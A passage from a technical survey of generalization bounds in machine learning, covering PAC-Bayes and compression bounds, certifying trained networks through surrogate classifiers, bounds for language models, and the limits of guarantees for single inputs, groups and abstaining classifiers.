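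*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes uniform-convergence bounds as vacuous at practical scale. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that the success of very large networks is less surprising than many theorists suggest, and points to newer bounds that tighten as a network gains parameters. Like PAC-Bayes bounds, these depend on the trained model and on preferences among classifiers set before training.

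### The right answer to a different question

VC bounds are arguably not loose for the question they answer, which is how many examples are enough when one knows nothing about the data except that some rule in the class fits. The stream-of-dots example shows that no learner can do much better under those conditions, apart from constants and, for some learners, a logarithm. Even Buntine accepted ignoring the sample when planning how many examples to collect, since there is no sample yet.

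The guarantee also has some value because it covers unlikely cases. Cohn and Tesauro's real-number tasks came close to the worst-case rate, although nobody had designed them to. A bank that buys a classifier for a new kind of document can't be sure that its data will be as easy to classify as the mail.

Someone who has 7,291 labelled digits knows more than the theorem assumes, and a bound can only be tighter if it uses some of that knowledge. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound for large networks state which distributions it is meant to be tight for, or what it assumes about the learning algorithm.

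## Bounds computed from the trained model

A VC bound is the same for all classifiers in a class that have the same training error. A bound can be lower if it also depends on which classifier training produced and how much that classifier could change without making more mistakes. The usual tool is the *PAC-Bayes bound*, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s. It applies to a randomised classifier, and its selection penalty measures how far the result of training is from a distribution fixed in advance.

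### The PAC-Bayes bound

Before seeing any data, one fixes a distribution P over classifiers, the *prior*. After training, one picks a second distribution Q, the *posterior*, which may depend on the data in any way. The randomised classifier draws a new rule from Q for every image it labels, so its training error and true error are averages over Q. The selection cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

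KL(Q‖P) = average, over classifiers h drawn from Q, of ln( Q(h) / P(h) ).

KL(Q‖P) is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as more of Q's weight falls on classifiers that had little probability under P. If P is spread evenly over N classifiers and Q evenly over K of them, KL(Q‖P) is ln(N/K). For K = 1 this is ln N, the same term as in the union bound.

The proof starts with a single classifier fixed in advance. The relative-entropy Chernoff bound uses the expression kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which measures how far a training error q is from a true error p. The training error of a fixed classifier is rarely far from its true error, and the average of e^(m·kl) over training sets of size m is at most 2√m.

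When we draw the classifier from P, the average of e^(m·kl) over both classifiers and training sets is still at most 2√m, because P doesn't depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the average of e^(m·kl) over P is at most 2√m/δ.

The next step switches from P to Q. For any function f of the classifier,

average of f over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of e^f over P ).

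To see why, rewrite the average of e^f over P as an average over Q of e^(f − ln(Q/P)), which can only lose terms, and use the fact that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Taking f = m·kl, and using the convexity of kl to move the averages inside it, gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

kl( training error of Q, true error of Q ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

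In a looser version that is easier to read, the true error is at most the training error plus √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m ). Because the bound holds for all Q simultaneously, one can search for the Q that makes it smallest.

### An example with weighted sums

Take a weighted-sum rule for one USPS digit, with its 257 numbers stored in 8 bits each. The union bound gave a limit of about 20% for a rule that makes no errors on the 7,291 training digits. Suppose each number could take any of 16 neighbouring values, in any combination, without changing the answer on a single training digit. Let P be uniform over all the rules and Q uniform over these harmless variations. Then

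KL(Q‖P) = 257 × ln(256/16) ≈ 713.

Adding ln(2√m/δ), which is 8.1 at 95% confidence, and dividing by 7,291 gives a limit of just under 10%.

Storing the numbers in 32 bits instead raises the union bound's limit to 78% but leaves the PAC-Bayes limit unchanged, because the range of harmless values and the whole class both contain 2^24 times as many settings.

Q can also include rules that make a few mistakes. If each weight could take 64 values with a training error of 1%, KL(Q‖P) would fall to 356 and the bound to 7.8%. A good Q balances how much the weights can vary against the errors this causes.

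For neural networks, P and Q are usually bell-shaped distributions over the weights. If P has centre w₀ and variance λ for every weight, and Q has centre w and variance s for a particular weight, that weight contributes

½ · ( s/λ − 1 + ln(λ/s) + (w − w₀)²/λ )

to KL(Q‖P). A weight is therefore expensive if it has to be very precise or has moved far from its starting value.

The guarantee covers the average error of the randomised classifier, and the trained network itself may do better or worse. For binary labels, a majority vote over Q has at most twice the randomised error, because the vote is wrong only where at least half of Q is wrong. Doubling a 10% bound to 20% loosens it considerably, and much of the later work tries to avoid this factor of two.

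### Counting bits

If Q puts all its weight on one trained classifier h, the classifier is no longer random and KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)). To keep this term small, P must give h a high probability. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) point out in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* that any compression scheme already provides a choice of P, since good compression assigns short codes to the most probable models.

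Fix a code, before seeing the data, that writes each classifier as a string of bits in such a way that no string is the beginning of another. The values 2^(−length) then add up to at most 1 and can serve as prior probabilities. A classifier with a code of C bits has a selection cost of C ln 2. Ordinary compressed files don't have this property, so one also pays for stating the length. In the form that Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use, this adds 2 ln C, and the bound becomes

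true error ≤ training error + √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, this is simply a union bound with unequal shares of δ.

With 60,000 examples and no training errors, an error bound of 10% allows the compressed network about 8,600 bits, or roughly one kilobyte. A network with a million weights stored in 32 bits each takes up four megabytes. To fit, it must lose most of its weights, or at least nearly all their precision, and still work.

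### The first useful numbers for neural networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. By comparison, a VC bound is vacuous on MNIST once the first layer has 72 units. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, trained a network normally, and then used gradient descent again to find the distribution Q over weights with the lowest PAC-Bayes bound. They reasoned that ordinary training succeeds when it reaches a large region of weights that all work about equally well. Their bounds on the error were between 16% and 22%, while bounds from held-out data were about 3%.

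Zhou and colleagues then computed a bound for a compressed network, in which most weights were set to zero and the rest shared a short list of values. They could save some of the bits needed to describe the network by adding random noise to the remaining weights, since a network that tolerates noise doesn't need its weights stated at full precision. This gave the first non-vacuous bound on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Random guessing on ImageNet is wrong 99.9% of the time, so even a very high bound can be non-vacuous. On MNIST, their bound was about 46% for a network with a test error of about 1%, according to a comparison in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

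Lotfi and colleagues compressed further in 2022 by training the weights along only a small number of directions. In the same comparison, their bound was 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR sets contain small colour photographs, in ten and a hundred classes respectively. In 2024 they extended the method to language models.

In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached a bound of 2.3% on MNIST for a randomised network whose test error was about 1.4%. That is close to what a test set would give, and one way to get such a tight bound is to build the prior from some of the data. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) reused Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' software and first trained an ordinary network on 20% of the MNIST training images to serve as the centre of the prior P. The final KL(Q‖P) was only 4.7 on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, where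 that first network was trained on 60% or 70% of the images.

A network has a great many weights, so a divergence this small means that the second stage of training barely changed them. The remaining images mainly served to measure the network's error rate. A PAC-Bayes bound built this way is very close to a hold-out bound, which accounts for much of its tightness.

### Certifying one network through another

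Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of the network as trained, without adding noise or compressing it. Their method uses a second classifier, the *surrogate*, for which a good bound is available. As in Kääriäinen's bounds, the network's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate at which the two disagree, because whenever the network misreads an image, the surrogate either misreads it too or labels it differently. Unlabelled images are enough to measure the disagreement, and the exact binomial calculation turns the measured rate into an upper limit on the true rate.

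The researchers set aside 10% of the training images for tuning and used a fifth of the rest, 10,800 images on MNIST and 9,000 on CIFAR-10, to measure disagreement. They built surrogates in several ways and computed bounds at 99% confidence. The trained networks had test errors of 0.50% on MNIST and 5.84% on CIFAR-10.

| How the surrogate gets its bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
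| Compressed to few bits | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Sample compression (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |

A bound based on the size of the weights, computed for the same MNIST network, came to about 300 million per cent.

The best row uses a hold-out bound for the surrogate. The surrogate's small training set was drawn at random, so the remaining labelled examples were a valid test set and the bound needed no penalty for selection. The bounds for methods that let training influence which examples or bits to keep include such a penalty.

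A weak surrogate loosens the bound in two ways, because the bound adds the surrogate's error to its rate of disagreement with the full network. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate had a test error of 14.95%, about nine points worse than the network it stood in for. The two must therefore disagree on at least about 9% of images, so the sum could not fall below 24% even with unlimited data. The compressed part of the surrogate was only about 30 bytes, added to a network that had already trained on half the images. Bazinet and colleagues found that the bound favoured additions so small that they improved that network only marginally, if at all.

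The method is more attractive when labels are scarce and unlabelled inputs are plentiful, because the network can then train on every labelled example. It can also compare two models when neither has a useful bound. Bazinet and colleagues trained two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to classify Amazon reviews, then reduced them to 4 bits per weight. In the best cases, the bound on disagreement between the original and reduced versions was about 2%, so switching to the smaller version could add at most about two percentage points to the error.

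### Certifying through the last hidden layer

Göring and colleagues also bound the error of the network as trained, but their second classifier takes little extra work to build because it has no weights of its own to train. The network's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers. To classify a new image, the second classifier finds the training images with the most similar lists and takes a majority vote of their labels.

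The procedure splits the training set into five parts and trains an extra network on each combination of four. It uses the part left out to estimate how often the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong and how often that rule disagrees with the extra network. It uses unlabelled images to estimate how often the extra network disagrees with the final network, which is trained on all five parts. The final network's error is at most the sum of the three true rates.

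Computing the limit requires five more training runs and a set of unlabelled images. Göring and colleagues used the 10,000 standard test images without their labels. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 network had rates of 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. With allowances for sampling error, the limit was 12.4%, against a test error of 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, the limit was 44.6% and the test error 19.4%. On MNIST, a smaller network had a limit of 2.6% and a test error of 0.6%.

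Using nearest neighbours makes this bound looser than it has to be. The held-out images have labels, so one could measure the extra network's error rate on them directly, and that rate can't exceed the sum of the first two. The nearest-neighbour step is still useful for diagnosing why a network generalises well or poorly. In one experiment, Göring and colleagues added a penalty that pushed images of the same class apart in the hidden layers. The networks still fitted nearly all their training images, but their accuracy on new ones fell sharply towards chance, and the nearest-neighbour rule got worse too. The penalty may have changed the networks in other ways, but this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

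For networks pretrained on other images, the method needs no extra runs, because it bounds the error of the nearest-neighbour rule itself, using a fifth of the labelled data. With the vision model DINOv2, the bound was 1.4% on CIFAR-10, where the rule's measured error was 0.9%, and 23.1% on ImageNet, where the measured error was 20.9%. These are ordinary hold-out bounds with a small allowance for trying several numbers of neighbours.

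The next table compares the results on images. Its last column gives the limit that the exact binomial method would produce, at 95% confidence, from the measured error on the 10,000 labelled test images that come with each data set.

| Result | Data | What the bound covers | Bound | Test error | Hold-out limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | Randomised network | 16–22% | about 2.5% | 2.8% |
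| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST | Compressed network | about 46% | about 1% | 1.2% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | MNIST | Compressed network | 11.6% | about 1% | 1.2% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST | Randomised network | about 2.3% | about 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | MNIST | Network as trained | 1.79% | 0.50% | 0.6% |
| Göring and colleagues | MNIST | Network as trained | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
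| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Network as trained | 17.36% | 5.84% | 6.2% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Network as trained | 12.4% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Network as trained | 44.6% | 19.4% | 20.1% |

The bounds have come down a long way since 2017, and the hold-out limit is still lower in every row.

### Language models and sparse features

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss on a text is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each token that came next, measured in bits per token. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so giving every token equal probability results in a loss of 15.62 bits per token, and a bound above that is vacuous.

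In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) tried to bound this loss by counting features inside the model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, here 64 out of 24,576. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran text through the model and called the set of all dictionary entries that became active the pool. If the pool has P entries and the dictionary has m, the union bound over possible pools contributes a term of at most P ln(em/P). They named this quantity the sparse semantic dimension.

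The model and the autoencoder stay frozen. The bound on the model's loss is the sum of several terms. The values below are for GPT-2 Small at 95% confidence, using 6,250 text sequences to find the pool and 70,000 others to measure the loss.

| Term | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Measured loss with the autoencoder in place and limited to the pool | 7.37 |
| Change in loss caused by the autoencoder | 0.22 |
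| Text that activates entries outside the pool | 0.20 |
| Selection cost for the pool | 6.96 |
| Remaining allowance for sampling error | 0.09 |
| Total | 14.84 |

The total is below the guessing level of 15.62 bits, so it is not vacuous. When only 1,000 sequences were used to find the pool, about a third of the test text activated something outside it, and the bound rose to 20.11 bits. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits, against a measured loss of 6.43 and a guessing level of 17.97. With the smaller pool sample it rose to 15.42 bits, which is still not vacuous. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal conclude that larger models have a tidier internal structure, but some of the difference comes from Gemma's smaller dictionary of 16,384 entries, which lowers the selection term in the bound.

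The pool for GPT-2 Small contained 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 entries, more than 99%, so this result doesn't support the idea that sparsity makes the bound work. At that size the formula P ln(em/P) is a poor approximation. It gives about 24,600, while the logarithm of the actual number of ways to leave out 177 entries is about 1,050. Using the exact count would reduce the selection term from 6.96 bits to about 1.4 and the whole bound to about 9.3.

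Even that is far above a simple test-set bound. The 70,000 test sequences were not used to train the model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the model's average loss on them and adds less than 0.1 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this bound would be numerically tighter, but defend theirs because it links the guarantee to the model's internal structure. All of these bounds assume that the sequences are drawn independently.

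### Language models that practise on checkable tasks

Zhu and colleagues studied *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a language model practises on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems or code with tests. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights, and needed a code of a few thousand bits to describe what training changed.

They first trained a large adjustment to the original model, the "teacher", in the ordinary way, with no limit on its description length. They then trained a "student" to imitate it. The student differs from the original model only through 3,984 numbers, each of which takes one of five values. Fixed random matrices spread these numbers over all the layers. The original model and the matrices are the same for every possible student, so they add nothing to the description length. Listing the five values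 takes 80 bits, and recording that there are five takes 4 more. For the programming student, most of the 3,984 numbers had the same value close to zero, and the full description took 3,426 bits. The longest description, for the student that writes database queries, took 7,987 bits, or about one kilobyte.

The bound is a lower limit on the student's accuracy, at 95% confidence, averaged over the randomness in its answers. In all four subjects it was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, which shows that the student learned something from practice that carries over to new problems of the same kind. The bound doesn't cover the teachers. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, so using a certified model means accepting that loss.

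Zhu and colleagues reserved no problems for testing, but a hold-out bound can be calculated from their formulas for comparison. For maths, they had 456,285 training problems and the penalty is about 11 points, about 2 of which come from estimating the student's training accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 problems. Their theorem for data not used in training has no code-length term. With 4,096 fresh problems, fewer than 1% of the number they trained on, the penalty would be 2.4 points. The same test would work for the teacher.

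Both approaches assume that the original model's training text did not contain the problems. If it contained some of them, the prior depends on the data, and neither bound is valid as stated.

### Thresholds on a line

PAC-Bayes bounds fail on some problems in a way that compression and tuning cannot fix. Livni and Moran gave an example in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), using one of the simplest classes in learning theory. The inputs are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each classifier answers "yes" above some cut-off and "no" otherwise. The bounds fail here even though fewer than 50 examples are enough to learn such a rule to within 25% error with 99% confidence, however large the numbers are.

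Livni and Moran proved that no PAC-Bayes bound can show this. For any learning method, any number of examples m and any value N, there is a distribution whose labels exactly follow a cut-off, but on which KL(Q‖P) is above N or the true error is above 25% for at least one sample in sixteen. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

The difficult distribution in the proof depends on the learning method, and no single distribution is difficult for every learner. If the input distribution is known, one can pick about 1/ε well-spaced cut-offs and spread the prior P evenly over them. A learner restricted to these cut-offs then has a KL term of only about ln(1/ε).

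Livni and Moran used Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns inside any sufficiently large structure, to find a distribution that defeats a given learner. The theory guarantees a large set of whole numbers on which the learner follows a nearly fixed rule. Its prediction for a new number depends on the training labels and on how many training numbers are smaller than the new one, and hardly at all on the values themselves. The distribution draws numbers from this set with equal probability, and the correct cut-off is in the middle.

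A learner that does well here has to answer "no" for most small numbers and "yes" for most large ones. Its probability of answering "yes" can change appreciably only at the m training numbers, so at one of them it must jump by roughly 1/m or more. If that training number moves between its two neighbours while the others stay fixed, the jump moves with it. Each position gives a different posterior, and each is equally likely to come up in the data. A single prior can't be close to all of these posteriors, and for a good share of the positions KL(Q‖P) is at least on the order of ln(number of positions)/m², apart from smaller factors. A larger range of numbers allows more positions, so the divergence grows without limit as the range grows.

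This matters only when the range is extraordinarily large. Livni and Moran call the slow growth perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. Even for two training examples, their formula gives no meaningful bound until the logarithm of the logarithm of the largest number exceeds 260 billion. On a computer that stores inputs in 64 bits, spreading P evenly over all 2^64 cut-offs keeps the selection cost to about 44 at most. With 1,000 examples and no training errors, that limits the error rate to about 5%.

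*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the result to other classes. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the number of rounds for which the opponent in the earlier game can be sure of asking for labels that could still go either way. This dimension is infinite for thresholds on the whole numbers. Any class with infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long lists of thresholds, so the same proof applies. Many classes with a small VC dimension have infinite Littlestone dimension.

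The main reply, *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021), pairs each training example with one from a ghost sample, as in the proof of the VC bound. The prior may depend on all the pairs, but not on which member of each pair was the real training example. For a class of VC dimension d and a suitable learner that minimises training error on n examples, the divergence is then at most d ln(2n). For thresholds and 1,000 examples, this limit is 7.6, whatever the range of the inputs. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) treats Livni and Moran's problem as solved by this work.

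The solution restores the VC guarantee, which is still loose. For the weighted-sum rules on the USPS digits, 257 × ln(14,582) is about 2,460, or 34% of the number of training examples, not counting the unstated constant in the new theorem.

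## Why a limit on overall error says little about one prediction

Better proofs, better priors and held-out data all tighten the limit on true error, which is an average over all inputs. Suppose a post office knew that its digit-reading system had a true error of exactly 1%, so that no limit could be tighter. If 2% of the digits were 7s with a bar through the stem, the system could still misread half of them.

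### What an average allows

Take any group of examples that makes up a share p of the total. The true error splits into two parts:

true error = p × (error inside the group) + (1 − p) × (error outside it).

The second part can't be negative. If the true error is at most ε, it follows that

error inside the group ≤ ε/p.

For ε = 1% and p = 2%, this gives 50%. With the same ε, a group that makes up 1% of the mail or less has a limit of 100% or more, so the reader may misread every image in the group. The hold-out limit of 4.8% for the support vector machine therefore guarantees nothing about any style of handwriting that appears on less than 4.8% of the mail.

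The error inside a group reaches ε/p only if the classifier makes all its mistakes there. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) reports a smaller gap between group and overall error in an experiment on 4,601 messages, each labelled as spam or genuine email. For each message, a program listed the labels it could not rule out, and it was designed to leave out the correct one at most 5% of the time. Over eight random splits of the data, it left out the correct label for 5.75% of test messages overall, but for 3.64% of genuine email and 9.06% of spam. About 39% of the messages were spam, so ε/p would have allowed an error of up to 15% on spam.

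Even when the distribution is known, a prediction rule that is right 90% of the time overall can always be wrong for some inputs. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which two independent quantities each follow the standard bell curve, and the task is to predict a range for the second from the value of the first. The smallest region by area that contains exactly 90% of all pairs is a disc with a radius of about 2.15. If the first quantity is 0, the disc gives the range ±2.15 for the second, which is right 96.8% of the time. If the first quantity is beyond ±2.15, which happens 3.2% of the time, the disc contains no values for the second, so the prediction is always wrong.

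### Four probabilities that are easy to confuse

| Probability | What is fixed | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error | The trained reader | The image and its label | The reader misreads 4% of all digits |
| Error within a group | The reader and the group | The image within the group, and its label | It misreads 30% of the 7s with a bar |
| Error at one input | The reader and the image | Only the label | It reads a squiggle as a 4, and half the people who draw it mean a 9 |
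| Failure probability δ | The learning method and the number of examples | The training set | At most 1% of offices end up with a reader whose true error is above the limit |

The reader always gives the same answer for the same image. If everyone who draws a certain image means a 7, the reader's error on that image is therefore either 0% or 100%, whatever its true error across all images.

We can average the error over both training sets and new images. With ε = 5% and δ = 1%, an office that trains a reader and then reads one envelope has at most a 0.99 × 5% + 1% chance of getting it wrong, or just under 6%. Like the 5%, this limit applies to an average over envelopes, so it doesn't limit the chance of misreading a particular smudged one.

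Vovk classifies guarantees by whether they hold fixed the training set, the new input, its label, or any combination. A hold-out bound fixes only the training set, so it doesn't account for the particular example being predicted.

### Inputs that never come up twice

The strongest guarantee for single images would be a set of possible digits that contains the correct one with probability at least 95%, for every image and every distribution. Vovk proved that a program with this guarantee is useless on any image whose probability of appearing is zero, because it has to include each of the ten digits at least 95% of the time. Its sets therefore contain at least 9.5 digits on average. The proof adapts an argument by Lei and Wasserman, who had shown that a program predicting a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, would have to give infinitely long ranges to meet the same kind of guarantee.

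To see why, suppose that a small region of similar images makes up one millionth of the mail, and that the program leaves out the digit 7 for these images 10% of the time. A training set of 7,291 images has a more than 99% chance of containing none from the region. Now suppose that a second stream of mail is identical, except that every image in the region is a 7. The training sets from the two streams differ less than 1% of the time, so the program still leaves out 7 for these images at least 9% of the time. In the second stream this is always a mistake, so the error rate in the region is above the promised limit of 5%. The same argument works for every other digit, and a smaller region rules out rates closer to 5%. The program usually has only images outside the region to learn from, and the IID assumption doesn't connect the labels of different images.

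Scanned images come in a finite number of versions, so an image can have a tiny probability instead of zero, but this changes almost nothing. If an image makes up one billionth of the mail, the program must still, by the same argument, include each digit more than 94.999% of the time.

The result does not apply to inputs that recur often. Buntine's steel plant had only 64 possible products, so a program could judge each product using only earlier copies of it. The result also does not apply if one assumes that similar inputs have similar labels. Lei and Wasserman built prediction ranges that become accurate at each input as the sample grows, if the distribution is smooth enough. Real mail probably meets some such condition, since the nearest-neighbour rule classifies it well, but a guarantee that relies on smoothness no longer holds if the distribution is not smooth enough.

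Estimating the probability of each label is no easier. A main result of Vovk and colleagues' 2005 book is that this is impossible from "diverse" data under the IID assumption alone. For example, in one stream of images, the writer of each image means to write a 9 with probability 30%. In another, every possible image has a fixed label, chosen in advance by tossing a weighted coin that gives a 9 with probability 30%. If no image repeats, the two streams produce the same kind of data, but the probability that a given image is a 9 is 30% in the first stream and either 0 or 1 in the second.

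Nouretdinov and colleagues made a similar distinction for inputs that never repeat. The IID assumption is often enough to predict labels in practice, but not to estimate their probability distribution. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proved that even a guaranteed range for the median outcome of patients with given characteristics is fundamentally as hard to find as a range for the next such patient's outcome. Normally, more data would make the estimate of a median more and more precise, while individual outcomes would keep varying.

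### Every group above a certain size

A weaker guarantee would cover every group that makes up at least a share p of the population, but not each individual. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies this using the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. Ranges that are right for 95% of patients overall could be wrong for everyone under 25, as long as they are right often enough for the other patients.

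The ε/p calculation gives one solution. To be wrong for at most 5% of any group that makes up a tenth of all patients, it is enough to be wrong for at most 0.5% of patients overall. The ranges then have to be 99.5% ranges, which are much wider than 95% ranges. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better without assumptions about the distribution. Let L(c) be the shortest average range that somebody who knew the distribution could use to be right a fraction c of the time. If a method is wrong at most a fraction α of the time in every group of share p, and no exact combination of patient characteristics has positive probability, their theorem implies that

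average length of its ranges ≥ (1 − α) · L(1 − αp).

For α = 5% and p = 10%, the ranges must be at least 95% as wide as the shortest possible 99.5% range. If the outcomes follow a bell curve of constant width around the prediction, the ranges must be at least 36% wider than ordinary 95% ranges.

This is again because patients don't repeat, so the data can't rule out that a patient's characteristics fully determine the outcome. In that case, the characteristics also determine which patients the method is wrong for. If these patients make up more than 0.5% of all patients, one can add others until the group reaches 10%, and the method will be wrong for more than 5% of that group. A method can avoid this only by making its errors at random instead of always on the same patients. For example, it could use even wider ranges and sometimes give no range at all, but this reduces the average length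 by at most the factor 1 − α.

### Answering "don't know"

A classifier that can answer "don't know" can avoid guessing about inputs it has no information about. In 1988, Rivest and Sloan proposed a version of PAC learning in which the learner must be reliable, meaning it never gives a wrong answer, and useful, meaning it rarely answers "don't know".

The simplest reliable learner keeps every classifier in the class that fits the training data and answers only when they all agree. In the ink-counting example, suppose the 1 with the most ink in the training set has 70 inked pixels and the 0 with the least has 74. Every cut-off that fits the data calls an image with up to 70 inked pixels a 1 and an image with 74 or more a 0, so the learner says "don't know" only for images with 71, 72 or 73. If some cut-off is always right, every answer is correct, so the guarantee holds for each single image.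 The impossibility results don't apply because of this assumption, which is called realizability.

The drawback of a reliable learner is that it refuses to answer on some inputs. With 1,000 training images, the ink counter refuses at most 0.2% of images on average, because a new image can fall in the gap only if it is the heaviest 1 or the lightest 0 among all 1,001. On the stream of dots from the 1989 lower bound, a learner that has 160 examples and must always guess misreads about 16% of the dots. A reliable learner would refuse every dot in a position it has not seen, which is about 31% of them.

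According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener showed in 2010 that, for a finite class and labels without noise, such a learner can be perfect on the inputs it answers while the share it answers approaches 100%. A union bound shows how fast. Consider the set of classifiers that fit the training data, and the region of inputs on which they disagree. No training example can lie in that region, because it would have eliminated at least one of them. A class H has 2^|H| subsets, so the probability that the surviving subset has a region of disagreement larger than ε is at most 2^|H| · e^(−εn). With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner therefore refuses at most a share

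( |H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / n

of inputs. The bound on true error for a finite class contained ln|H|, but this one contains |H| itself. For the 258 cut-offs, 1,000 images and 95% confidence, it comes to 18%, about ninety times the average for this class.

With an infinite class, a reliable learner may be unable to answer for any point it has not seen, even if the VC dimension is small. Suppose the inputs are points on a circle, and each rule answers "yes" on one side of a straight line. This class has a VC dimension of only 3. But if all the training points are "yes", then for any new point, some line separates it from all of them, so the learner cannot answer.

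When labels are noisy, there may be no classifier that fits the data perfectly. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a 2011 follow-up in which Wiener and El-Yaniv learned a "weakly optimal" selective classifier for this case. Under Bernstein-type conditions, it abstains less often as data accumulate. These conditions roughly require that any classifier with nearly the lowest error agree with the best one on most inputs.

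Most practical systems refuse to answer when a confidence score is low, which is called *selective classification*. Chow showed in 1970 that if a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal a penalty of c, the ideal rule is to answer only when the probability of being wrong is below c. That probability is unknown in practice, so Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used the highest probability that a neural network gives to any label, and chose the cut-off to guarantee a desired error rate with high confidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that Geifman and El-Yaniv reached a top-5 error of 2% on ImageNet while answering for 60% of the images. Top-5 error counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

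The 2% is again an average, now over the images the network answers. The ε/p calculation still applies, so the network could be wrong on every photograph of a kind that makes up 2% of the answered images. A confidence score helps if it is low where the network is often wrong, but a network can also be confidently wrong about a whole group. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) objects that such methods control the error for a single target fixed in advance, and proposes a certificate that covers several quantities at once.

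*Universal Well-Calibrated Algorithm for On-line Classification* (Vovk, 2002) treats "don't know" as a prediction set that contains every label. Vovk proved that one algorithm keeps the long-run rate of wrong answers at or below any chosen level, whatever the distribution, and abstains as rarely as any method that meets the same limit. The rate is a fraction of all inputs, including the unanswered ones, so if the algorithm answers half of the inputs and is wrong on 1% of the total, it is wrong on 2% of its answers.

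### Testing named groups

A post office that worries about 7s with a bar can check them separately. If they make up 2% of the mail, about 40 of the 2,007 test digits will be barred 7s. If the reader gets 2 of them wrong, the exact hold-out limit for the group is 15% at 95% confidence, against 4.8% for all digits. If the office checks 100 groups of this size and wants all the limits to hold at once, it has to divide δ by 100, which raises the limit for 2 mistakes out of 40 to 27%.

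A program can also adjust its predictions group by group. When Vovk set the spam program's standard separately for spam and for genuine email, the error rates became 5.15% and 5.10%. But the program could not rule out either label for 1.15% of messages, up from 0.41%. Vovk advises against groups with fewer than about 100 examples.

With infinitely many groups, the outcome depends on how rich the collection is. Barber and colleagues measured this by its VC dimension, treating each group as a rule that outputs "yes" for its members. They proved, under a slightly stronger definition, that if the VC dimension is at least about twice the number of examples n, the ranges must be as wide to protect all the groups as to protect every conceivable group. If it is well below pn/ln²n, ranges close to the best of their kind are possible. Groups defined by a weighted sum of 256 measurements have a VC dimension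 of 257. With p = 10% and half of 7,291 examples set aside for adjusting the ranges, pn/ln²n is about 5, and the result includes an unstated constant, so neither theorem settles this case.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes another partial way around the impossibility results, which is to weight each input and require the weighted average error to equal the target rate. Weights of 1 inside a group and 0 outside give the usual group guarantee. Weights that vary gradually can represent groups without sharp boundaries, such as images similar to a given one. If the requirement had to hold for every possible weighting, it would again amount to a guarantee for each single input, which is impossible.

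### Learning for many groups at once

Checking groups shows where a classifier fails but doesn't improve it. *Multi-group learning*, which Rothblum and Yona formalised in 2021, aims for a single classifier that does well on all of them. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) states the goal as follows. With high probability, for every group g in a collection 𝒢,

error within g ≤ lowest error within g of any rule in the class + ε.

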